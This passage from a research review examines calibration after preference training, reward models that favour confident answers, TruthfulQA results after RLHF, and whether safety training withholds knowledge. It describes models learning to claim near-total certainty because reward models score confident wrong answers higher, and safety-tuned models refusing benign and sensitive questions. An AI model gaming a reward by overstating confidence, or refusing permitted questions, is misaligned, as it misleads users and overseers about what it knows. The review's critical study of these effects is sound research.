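CFT lowered ECE the most on every model and slightly raised accuracy. It also seems to have kept most of the benefits of preference training. GPT-4 compared replies from before and after CFT and chose the later ones 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

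RCFT's accuracy gains are harder to believe. RCFT added 17 to 23 points on these test questions but only 2 to 8 on ARC-Challenge, a separate science exam. Overlap between the training and test questions could produce that pattern, and the paper doesn't describe a check for overlap.

The team explains the difference between the two methods with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Fine-tuning can bring ECE to zero without losing accuracy below this threshold, which they call the calibratable regime, but a model above it has to give up some calibration for its extra accuracy. They place preference-trained models below the threshold and RCFT's more accurate models above it.

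But the definition doesn't establish that such a trade-off must exist. Any model could keep its answers and use its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer, which would bring the ECE of its chosen answers to zero without lowering its accuracy. A threshold could still describe what fine-tuning achieves in practice, but the team says finding it for a real model is an open problem.

The paper's own ablation also raises doubts about RCFT's calibration term. For Tulu 3, adding the term lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4%, while ECE barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.090. OLMo 2 and Mistral also lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%. Plain CFT is therefore more convincing than RCFT.

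CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less secure than it appears in the table. On the science exam, CFT brought OLMo 2's ECE to 0.023, against 0.116 for temperature scaling. But when the team evaluated the methods again with 14 bins instead of ten, temperature scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.027 against 0.057 for CFT. Jin and colleagues' test also showed that the repair can fail when the training data comes from another domain.

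The method also needs a fixed set of answer options, and the team leaves free-form answers to future work. Nobody has yet shown that the method lowers a model's confidence when the model invents an answer to an open-ended question about an obscure fact.

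## Stated confidence and the reward models that favor it

Preference training can also change how sure a model claims to be. Many reward models score a reply higher when it includes a high confidence rating, even if the answer is poor. A language model trained against such a reward model can get a higher score by claiming to be certain. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this explanation directly and tried to fix the problem.

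The first experiment compared public models before and after preference training, using a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO and Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO. Each model answered commonsense multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training but clustered at the top afterwards. The same thing happened on five other sets of questions.

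### Identical answers with different ratings

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models cause this using RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt asked for a rating, so the added line fit.

They tested several reward models, including ArmoRM, which developers use for PPO. They also tested Tulu 2 after DPO, since the change in a reply's probability during DPO gives an implied reward. The table shows how many times each model preferred each option.

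| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings: better reply / worse reply | 2,737 / 231 | 2,240 / 745 |
| Better reply twice: high rating / low rating | 2,884 / 89 | 1,780 / 1,205 |
| Worse reply twice: high rating / low rating | 2,598 / 374 | 1,755 / 1,222 |
| Better reply with low rating / worse reply with high rating | 1,198 / 1,754 | 1,922 / 1,063 |

When replies had no confidence ratings, ArmoRM picked the better one 92% of the time. When the better reply had a low confidence rating and the worse one a high rating, that fell to 41%. Tulu 2's rate fell less, from 75% to 64%.

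ArmoRM preferred the high rating for 87% of the worse replies, which is a problem. Its figure for better replies, where that preference is reasonable, was 97%, so quality had some effect. Tulu 2 had a weaker preference that was almost unrelated to quality, at 59% for worse replies and 60% for better ones.

The test probably overstates the bias somewhat. When the researchers removed the request for a rating from the prompt, the reward models still favored high ratings, but less strongly. The "worse" replies also aren't always wrong. One sensibly explains how to clean a car, so a confidence rating of 2 out of 10 would be strange for it.

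### Two ways to correct the reward

The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of twelve public datasets. Where the datasets included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap, because two replies to a math problem can reach the same correct answer by different routes. They then made four versions of each pair, with a high and a low rating on both the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$, and trained an existing reward model on this loss:

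$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{high}) - r(x,y_w^{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_l^{low}) - r(x,y_l^{high})\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the reward model to score good replies higher when they state high confidence, and the second trains it to score bad replies higher when they state low confidence. PPO then runs as usual with the new reward model. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask for a confidence rating, so that the language model can learn from the change.

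PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO:

1. Remove the confidence rating from the reply.
2. Score what is left with the ordinary reward model, which gives $\hat r$.
3. Compare $\hat r$ with $\bar r$, a running average of recent scores.
4. Rescale the rating to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and calculate the final reward:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

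The main experiments use $w = 2$. Suppose the average score is 1 and a poor answer scores −1. If the model rated its confidence at 9 out of 10, the adjustment is $2 \times (-2) \times 0.4 = -1.6$, and the reward falls to −2.6. If it rated its confidence at 1 for the same answer, the adjustment is +1.6 and the reward is 0.6, which is 3.2 points higher.

This rule discourages confident bad answers, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence. With $w = 2$ it simplifies to

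$$r = \bar r + 2s\,(\hat r - \bar r)$$

The reward is linear in $s$, so the model maximizes it by stating a confidence of 10 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one. It never gains by stating 6, even when that is its actual confidence, whereas the Brier score would reward it for doing so. A below-average score also doesn't mean that an answer is false, since the reward model measures what people prefer.

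Another side effect is that a model that states no confidence has no reason to improve its answer, because at $s = 0$ the reward equals the average regardless of the answer's quality. This may be why conversation quality fell slightly as Leng and colleagues raised $w$ from 0.5 to 2. The score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions, went from 8.03 to 7.87.

### What the remedies changed

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of questions on math, science, common sense, counting, professional knowledge and misconceptions. They also ran PPO with the confidence prompts but with the ordinary reward model. The table shows Llama's average results over the six sets when it answered without reasoning first.

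| Llama 3 8B | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.426 | 0.551 | 51.5% | 94% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% | 95% |
| Ordinary PPO with confidence prompts | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% | almost 100% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% | 92% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% | 87% |

The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average stated confidence if a model is overconfident at every level.

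The third row gives the best evidence that reward models cause overconfidence. When the model had to state its confidence during PPO and the ordinary reward model scored the result, the model learned to report near-total certainty on almost everything. Its confidence ratings were then barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on Mistral, where average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.41.

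In most of Leng and colleagues' Llama results, ordinary PPO improved calibration over SFT, although they also write that it makes calibration worse. It lowered ECE on four of the six question sets, and on five of six when the model reasoned first. Most of the overconfidence in these models was there before PPO began. The SFT Llama model's stated confidence was already about 94%. PPO raised that by about a point and raised accuracy by more, so the gap between them shrank. On Mistral, PPO raised ECE by less than 0.01 on average.

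Both remedies lowered ECE. On Mistral, the average fell from 0.40 to 0.33 with PPO-M and to 0.35 with PPO-C. But AUROC stayed close to 0.5, and on Mistral PPO-M lowered it from 0.54 to 0.52. On the commonsense questions, for example, PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, while AUROC went from 0.582 to 0.584 and accuracy from 76.4% to 77.0%. The model became less overconfident, but its stated confidence was not a much better guide to which answers were wrong. Combining the two remedies did no better than using one.

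The DPO version, CDPO, is more convincing. It adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, using DPO's implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. Leng and colleagues applied it to models already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same Mistral model further with ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs.

| Mistral-7B, average of six sets | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
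|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.396 | 0.550 | 55.2% |
| After DPO | 0.395 | 0.553 | 55.7% |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.325 | 0.541 | 56.4% |
| CDPO | 0.264 | 0.609 | 56.4% |

On Llama 3 8B, CDPO lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.498 to 0.329. It also raised AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, from 0.532 to 0.579. The extra training data alone produced about half of the ECE improvement, but only CDPO raised AUROC, so the ratings did become more informative. With an AUROC of about 0.6, they are still a weak guide to which answers to trust.

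### Doubt in preference data

A reward model may favor confidence because it learns from people's choices, and people seem to dislike expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* looked for phrases of certainty and doubt in four datasets used to train a public reward model, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with phrases of doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with phrases of certainty.

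But raters also chose plain texts slightly more often than ones with phrases such as "I'm certain", so the bias in this data is against doubt rather than toward confidence.

These differences are small, and the comparison didn't control for whether the texts were correct. If people hedge more when they are wrong, some of the penalty is deserved. At least one of the datasets is synthetic, so not every judgment came from a person.

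The preference in the data was slight, but the reward model trained on it showed a much stronger one. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. On the usual scale for reward models, the gap between plain and doubtful means that over 99% of people would prefer the plain version. The test replies were only openings such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores may not carry over to complete answers.

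The same study found a matching change in OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models. The base and supervised models expressed doubt more often than certainty, but the RLHF model expressed certainty more often.

A model can mislead people without sounding emphatic. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on answers that expressed neither confidence nor doubt about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on answers marked as certain. When the model expressed doubt, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges will therefore make a model seem more certain to its users, even if it adds no expressions of certainty.

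Overconfidence may have sources other than preference data. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also considers biases in pretraining text and in the example answers used for fine-tuning. Such biases would fit Leng and colleagues' SFT models, which were very confident before any preference training.

### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since 2024 but still favor stated confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared versions of the same answer that began with "The answer is..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

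A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five reward models tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct.

Fein and colleagues also attached a rating of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They checked whether the reward model preferred higher ratings on the questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation ranged from about zero in the oldest model to 0.35 in the leading one, so the better reward models connect confidence with correctness, but weakly.

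Their repair works inside the reward model, which turns each reply into a long list of numbers, $h$, before computing a score. They averaged these numbers over hedged replies and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) that represents hedging. They then removed that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the score no longer depends on how far a reply lies along the direction. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. They still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on those they had ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

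The same approach was less reliable for the confidence ratings. At full strength, it raised the correlation for one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the leading model from 0.35 to 0.13. When a reward model already connects confidence with correctness, removing the direction can discard useful information. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected confidence scores, so nobody knows yet whether the correction would make an assistant better calibrated.

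The bias may also depend on whether the judge compares answers or scores them one at a time. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) tested a language model as a judge in several languages. When the model compared two equally correct answers that differed only in style, it preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. When it scored answers one at a time, hedging made no meaningful difference. A pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in those scores too, but it mostly disappeared after the researchers repaired faulty templates.

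A judge's preference for a style can matter a lot in training even if it only breaks ties. Two replies from the same model often have similar content, so style can decide which one the judge marks as better. If the judge consistently favors one style, even slightly, preference training can make that style much more likely.

### Is it worth asking a model how sure it is?

If reward models favor high confidence ratings, a chatbot's stated confidence should be a poor guide to its accuracy. Yet in 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* found that for several RLHF models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found stated confidence very poorly calibrated in six newer open models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things.

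The 2023 study mainly compared stated confidence with how often the model gave the same answer when asked a question ten times. It used this agreement to estimate token probabilities, which most of the companies didn't provide. Each cell below gives the ECE for agreement, for stated confidence in a single guess, and for stated confidence when the model listed four guesses with a probability for each.

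| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

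On the science questions in SciQ, asking only for a probability helped little, and with Claude 2 it did slightly worse than agreement. Most of the improvement came from having the model list four guesses. The idea came from the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

The evidence was weakest for Llama 2, the only open model. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement did, but a worse Brier score after temperature scaling (0.186 against 0.156). The models in the later study are all open, and most are smaller than Llama 2 70B, so they may be worse at stating calibrated confidence.

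The questions and the scoring differ even more. In the 2023 study, models wrote their own short answers and rated the guess they thought most likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and asked for confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. Suppose a model picks the right option 80% of the time and gives its pick a confidence of 85%. Its ECE for those picks is 0.05. If it also gives 85% when asked about each of the other options, its ECE over all four is 0.60, because only a quarter of the options are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a close average of 0.61 for percentages, so their result may reflect how readily models endorse any answer they are shown more than how confident they are in answers they chose.

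Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked after the answer was in the conversation, and models tend to trust an answer presented as their own. In the 2023 study, asking ChatGPT for its confidence in a separate second turn raised ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340, which is worse than the ECE from sampled agreement.

The 2023 results support asking a chatbot for several possible answers and their probabilities in one reply, then checking those probabilities on questions with known answers. They can't show whether post-training made stated confidence better or worse, because the study didn't measure it in base models. The later study measured stated confidence in base models too and found that tuning made it worse.

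## TruthfulQA scores after training on helpfulness and harmlessness data

A badly calibrated model can still give true answers, so the effect of post-training on truthfulness has to be tested separately from calibration. Results on TruthfulQA, a popular test, are mixed. When Li and colleagues trained four open models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy fell by an average of 25%, but OpenAI and Meta reported large gains after training on their own data. Differences in how each team asked the questions and marked the answers probably explain some of the disagreement.

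### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

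Base models learn to predict text that often contains popular errors, so a model that predicts text better may also repeat those errors more often. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models in the families they tested were generally the least truthful.

The benchmark is therefore not a general test of knowledge. A model may have learned the facts about mirrors and still repeat the superstition, and a change of prompt or tone can raise its score without adding to its knowledge. The selection of questions also worked against GPT-3. Lin and colleagues removed most draft questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, leaving 437, then wrote 380 more without testing them on that model. Another model could score higher just because it differs from GPT-3.

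In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes its own answer, which counts as true if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that gave only that answer would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that are both true and informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions and true and informative answers to 87%. The best model they tested scored 58% and 21% on the same measures.

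The original multiple-choice version doesn't ask the model to choose. It compares the probabilities the model gives to a set of true and false reference answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in \text{all}} p(a \mid q)}$$

Other researchers show the model the answer options. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) asks for the letter of the single correct answer, while Li and colleagues ask the model to repeat that answer's text. "No comment" counts as wrong in both versions.

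### Four open models trained on Anthropic's data

Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B using SFT on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, followed by either PPO or DPO. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 25%, mostly during SFT.

That 25% is probably a relative change, because the paper also reports a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which is 31% only in relative terms. A model that starts at 38% would then lose about 9.5 points.

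The final paper shows each model's TruthfulQA score only as a bar without a number. An earlier version covered five Pythia models and did print the scores:

| Training | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.9% | 36.8% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 25.6% | 13.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 24.2% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
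| DPO | 30.5% | 34.1% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The questions had four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. The largest model started well above that range and fell to about chance after SFT or PPO. With 817 questions, a drop of 12 points is too large to be noise.

The three smallest models scored far below chance even before training. The false options are meant to be tempting, so misconceptions can lower a model's score below chance, but they can't easily explain a score of zero. More likely, these models weren't repeating any of the options. Li and colleagues left models this small out of the final version because the models didn't consistently follow the required format.

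The same problem may affect the larger models after training. In the final version, the four base models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time, but the paper gives no such figure for the trained models. Anthropic's data consists of conversations, so a model trained on it may comment on the options instead of repeating one. Marking can also be ambiguous, as with a sample reply in the paper that gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a false one.

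Some of the loss could still be real. The SFT stage trained the models to copy replies that crowdworkers had preferred, and Li and colleagues suggest that truthfulness fell because few of the preferences in the data were about truth.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the change in truthfulness. For SFT on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a few examples seemed to account for most of the change. Removing such examples might reduce the decline, but the researchers present this as a possible use of their method, not as a tested fix.

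The experiment also gives only weak evidence about the effect of model size. In the final version, the SFT learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was fifty times higher for the smallest model than for the two largest.

### Gains in InstructGPT, Llama 2 and GPT-4

InstructGPT was OpenAI's first family of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared base, SFT and RLHF models at three sizes. They trained one RLHF version with PPO alone and another, which they call InstructGPT, with ordinary pretraining text mixed into PPO.

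The table shows results on the free-answer version of TruthfulQA, with six trivia questions and their answers in the prompt. Each cell gives the share of answers that models trained as judges rated true, then the share they rated both true and informative.

| Size | Base | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 31.2% / 19.3% | 32.4% / 26.7% | 54.6% / 52.4% | 29.7% / 28.5% |
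| 6B | 22.0% / 18.6% | 43.6% / 25.3% | 58.6% / 57.4% | 47.6% / 46.4% |
| 175B | 28.4% / 25.1% | 51.5% / 27.1% | 75.5% / 75.2% | 71.2% / 68.9% |

In the largest model, SFT raised the share of true answers by 23 points but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 2, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from uninformative answers. By contrast, almost all of PPO's true answers were also informative.

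The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from how Lin and colleagues selected questions against GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found an improvement only a couple of points smaller on the unfiltered questions.

The scores depend heavily on the prompt, though. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models with an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this instruction, the largest base model's share of true answers rose from 28% to 44%, while its share of true and informative answers stayed at about 25%. The largest InstructGPT model fell on both measures, to 61.0% and 31.5%. Its lead over the base model in true and informative answers shrank from 44 points to 7.

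OpenAI also measured how often the models made things up in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The paper gives a rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, which looks like a clear success for RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of the models, adds the SFT stage:

| Combined across sizes | Base | SFT | InstructGPT |
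|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

SFT removed most of the invented content, but the RLHF models invented more than twice as much as the SFT models. At both stages, one measure improved while the other got worse, so a better TruthfulQA score doesn't mean that a model makes things up less often. Length might explain part of the difference in invented content, because a short summary has less room for it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model sometimes gave very short or degenerate replies in a separate toxicity test.

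In 2023, Meta reported that the largest Llama 2 base model, with 70 billion parameters, gave true and informative answers to about 50% of the questions, and the chat version to about 64%. Meta had trained the chat version with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so a model can have extensive safety training and still score higher on TruthfulQA. OpenAI plotted a large improvement for GPT-4 after RLHF but did not give the scores as numbers.

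### Why the results point in opposite directions

Model size is an obvious possible explanation, since OpenAI's and Meta's largest models were 10 to 25 times bigger than the biggest in Li and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on its own helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to HackerNoon's *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance*, a repost of part of Anthropic's 2022 paper, this training improved the larger models' results on almost all standard language tests but made the small models' results worse.

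But size can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model is slightly smaller than the smallest Pythia model in the final paper, yet its share of true and informative answers rose from 19% to 52% after PPO.

The preference data probably matters more. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke harmful replies. When judging helpfulness, they could easily have preferred a fluent reply that repeated a misconception.

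When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they instructed contractors to reward humility.

InstructGPT is also weak evidence about harmlessness training, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data and the resulting model often followed harmful instructions. Its gain on TruthfulQA shows that preference training can make answers more truthful, but not how refusal training affects truthfulness.

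The studies also differ in question format. OpenAI let its models write freely and gave credit for cautious answers in the simple truth score. Li and colleagues required an exact choice, so a model that became more cautious or more talkative would lose points. This could explain much of the difference at the SFT stage, where most of the truthful answers OpenAI's largest model gained were uninformative, but not the gain from PPO, which was almost entirely in informative answers.

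Running both versions of the test on the same checkpoints would be the best way to settle this. If Li and colleagues' trained models still gave more false answers when writing freely, the evidence that training reduced their truthfulness would be much stronger.

### TruthfulQA beside tests of knowledge

RLHF improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but hardly changed its exam scores. OpenAI found that the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of the exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. If preference training had taught the model new facts, its exam scores should have risen too. The improvement on TruthfulQA therefore probably reflects a change in which answers the model tends to give more than a gain in factual knowledge.

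The open model Tulu 3 shows the same difference between training stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version scored about 47% on TruthfulQA after SFT, 56% after DPO and 55% after RLVR. Its score on PopQA, which tests recall of often obscure facts, stayed at about 29% throughout, so DPO raised the TruthfulQA score without improving recall of these facts.

Some of those nine points may not reflect truthfulness either. Tulu 3's score uses the probabilities of the reference answers, as in the formula above, and DPO tends to sharpen probabilities. Suppose a model gives the true answer 60% of the probability on six questions and 40% on four others. Its score is 52%. If training pushes every preference close to certainty without reversing any of them, the score rises to about 60%, even though the model is now much more confident in the false answer on four questions.

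PPO made InstructGPT worse at some other tasks. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 on SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and from 35.3 to 27.8 on DROP, which asks for reasoning about numbers in a passage. Both tests measure reading more than recall, but these drops show that a model can improve on TruthfulQA while getting worse at other tasks.

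Mixing pretraining text into PPO brought the scores back to 69.9 and 33.3 but reduced the gain in true and informative answers on TruthfulQA by about six points. Ouyang and colleagues found that raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default didn't fully restore the scores, and sharply lowered the reward.

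### Helpfulness and harmlessness data separately

None of these experiments separates harmlessness data from the rest of the training, but *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) uses separate datasets for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Its helpfulness data is 20,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, and its harmlessness data is 27,186 safe question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails collection. For honesty, it trains on part of TruthfulQA itself, expanded to 5,678 examples, and tests on the rest.

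That design doesn't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Alpaca and BeaverTails differ in topic, answer style and size, and any of these could cause a difference between the resulting models. Training on TruthfulQA also makes it much less useful as a test, because Lin and colleagues meant it for models that had seen none of its questions. A model can learn from the training half that the surprising answer is usually the right one.

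Anthropic's data would allow a better experiment because the crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness came from separate conversations. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on helpfulness comparisons and another on the same number of harmlessness comparisons, with replies of similar length, and train a third copy on both. They would then need to count true, false and noncommittal answers separately on TruthfulQA and on an ordinary knowledge test. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to decline more often could look more truthful on TruthfulQA and less knowledgeable on the other test.

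## Whether safety training removes knowledge or withholds it

A model that declines a question after safety training may have lost the answer, or it may still be able to produce it. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Adding safety examples to a fixed training set barely changed scores on general knowledge tests. In one open model, refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% during post-training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because training on refusal examples that contain no reasoning made some of them much worse at math or code.

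### Survey answers from 16 countries

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for withheld knowledge about public opinion. They put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models and compared the answers with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In one common version of the prompt, the model had to imagine being from a particular country and pick a number on a scale.

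The researchers sorted the questions by how likely safety training was to affect them, classing 47 as benign (such as how important family is), 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions covered topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. This gap was largest, at 37.6 percentage points, in ALLaM-7B, a model specialized in Arabic, and had no clear relation to model size. Models refused most often when the country was Palestine, whose opinions they also matched best.

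The alignment score measures how close an answer comes to the country's survey average:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{human}|}{y_{max} - y_{min}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y_{human}$ is the survey average, and the denominator is the length of the scale. If people average 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, it scores 0.67. The scores look more impressive than they are, because a model that always gave the midpoint would score at least 0.5. The survey average is never further from the midpoint than half the length of the scale.

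A refusal contains no number to score, so Zahraei and colleagues used the token probabilities at the start of the reply. They kept only the probabilities of the numbers on the scale, rescaled them to sum to one, and used them to calculate an average answer. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of starting its reply with "I", as in "I can't answer that". The other 2% is split among the numbers, with 0.2% on 1, 0.4% on 2, 1.2% on 3 and 0.2% on 4. After rescaling, these become 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, which average 2.7. If the survey average is 3, the withheld answer scores 0.9.

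On the sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 and given answers scored 0.690. Withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly blocks answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

### How much weight the gap can bear

A difference of 0.028 on a four-point scale is much smaller than the noise in the measurement. When the researchers reversed the numbering of the options for one Tulu 3 model, its scores on the sensitive questions moved by an average of 0.147. Some of these changes canceled out, but the net change was still 0.070, more than twice the 0.028 difference. The researchers also checked whether the most probable number matched the model's actual answer, and it did 92.5% of the time. That check covers only questions the model answered, where the first token is usually the answer itself,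 so it provides little evidence about refusals.

The two scores are also calculated differently, since a given answer is a single number and a withheld one is an average over several. Averages tend to fall nearer the middle of the scale, where many survey averages also lie. When Zahraei and colleagues scored both kinds of answer as averages and compared them question by question, the gap was 0.025, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. Even then, if a model spreads its probabilities more widely when it refuses, its average could move closer to the survey's without any extra knowledge.

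Mislabeled refusals don't explain the gap. Three people checked 500 replies that a judging model had labeled as refusals and found that 136 contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Leaving out replies of this kind raised the gap from 0.025 to 0.030. Correcting the labels lowered the average excess refusal across all 26 models, but only from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

The choice of questions matters more. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the top quarter contained 222 questions, including the original 29. In this larger set, withheld and given answers had the same average score, although the withheld probabilities still matched the spread of human answers slightly better. On the 788 moderate questions, the withheld answers were slightly worse than the given ones. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is limited to topics safety training targets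 directly. They may be right, but 29 questions they picked themselves are weak evidence.

The score measures how well a model reproduces average public opinion in surveys, which is also an odd standard of truth. A Jordanian who disagrees with the average Jordanian isn't mistaken, and neither is a model answering as a Jordanian. The results may not carry over to chemistry or history.

Zahraei and colleagues classify only 11 of the 29 questions as withheld, meaning that models refuse often but do well when they answer. On nine others, models answer readily but their answers are far from the survey average, which suggests a lack of knowledge. The remaining nine show neither problem. The groups are not clearly separate. The researchers describe questions about LGBTQ+ people as mainly withheld and those about gender equality as mainly wrong, yet the answers models gave averaged 0.58 on both topics.

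They also got some refusing models to answer, and in their published examples the answer was close to the survey average. But their study of the models' internal layers suggested that training had partly counteracted the information itself. In an appendix, they accept that both probably happen, with withholding the larger effect on sensitive questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats it as a hypothesis that safety training changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations. In the other direction, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that edits meant to make a model more truthful can weaken its refusals, because some of the same internal components affect both.

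### Refusals and accuracy from stage to stage

Comparing training stages gives better evidence that safety training withholds knowledge, because it doesn't require inferring answers from refusals. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model's results on the 29 sensitive questions across these stages.

| Stage | Refused | Score of given answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
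| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
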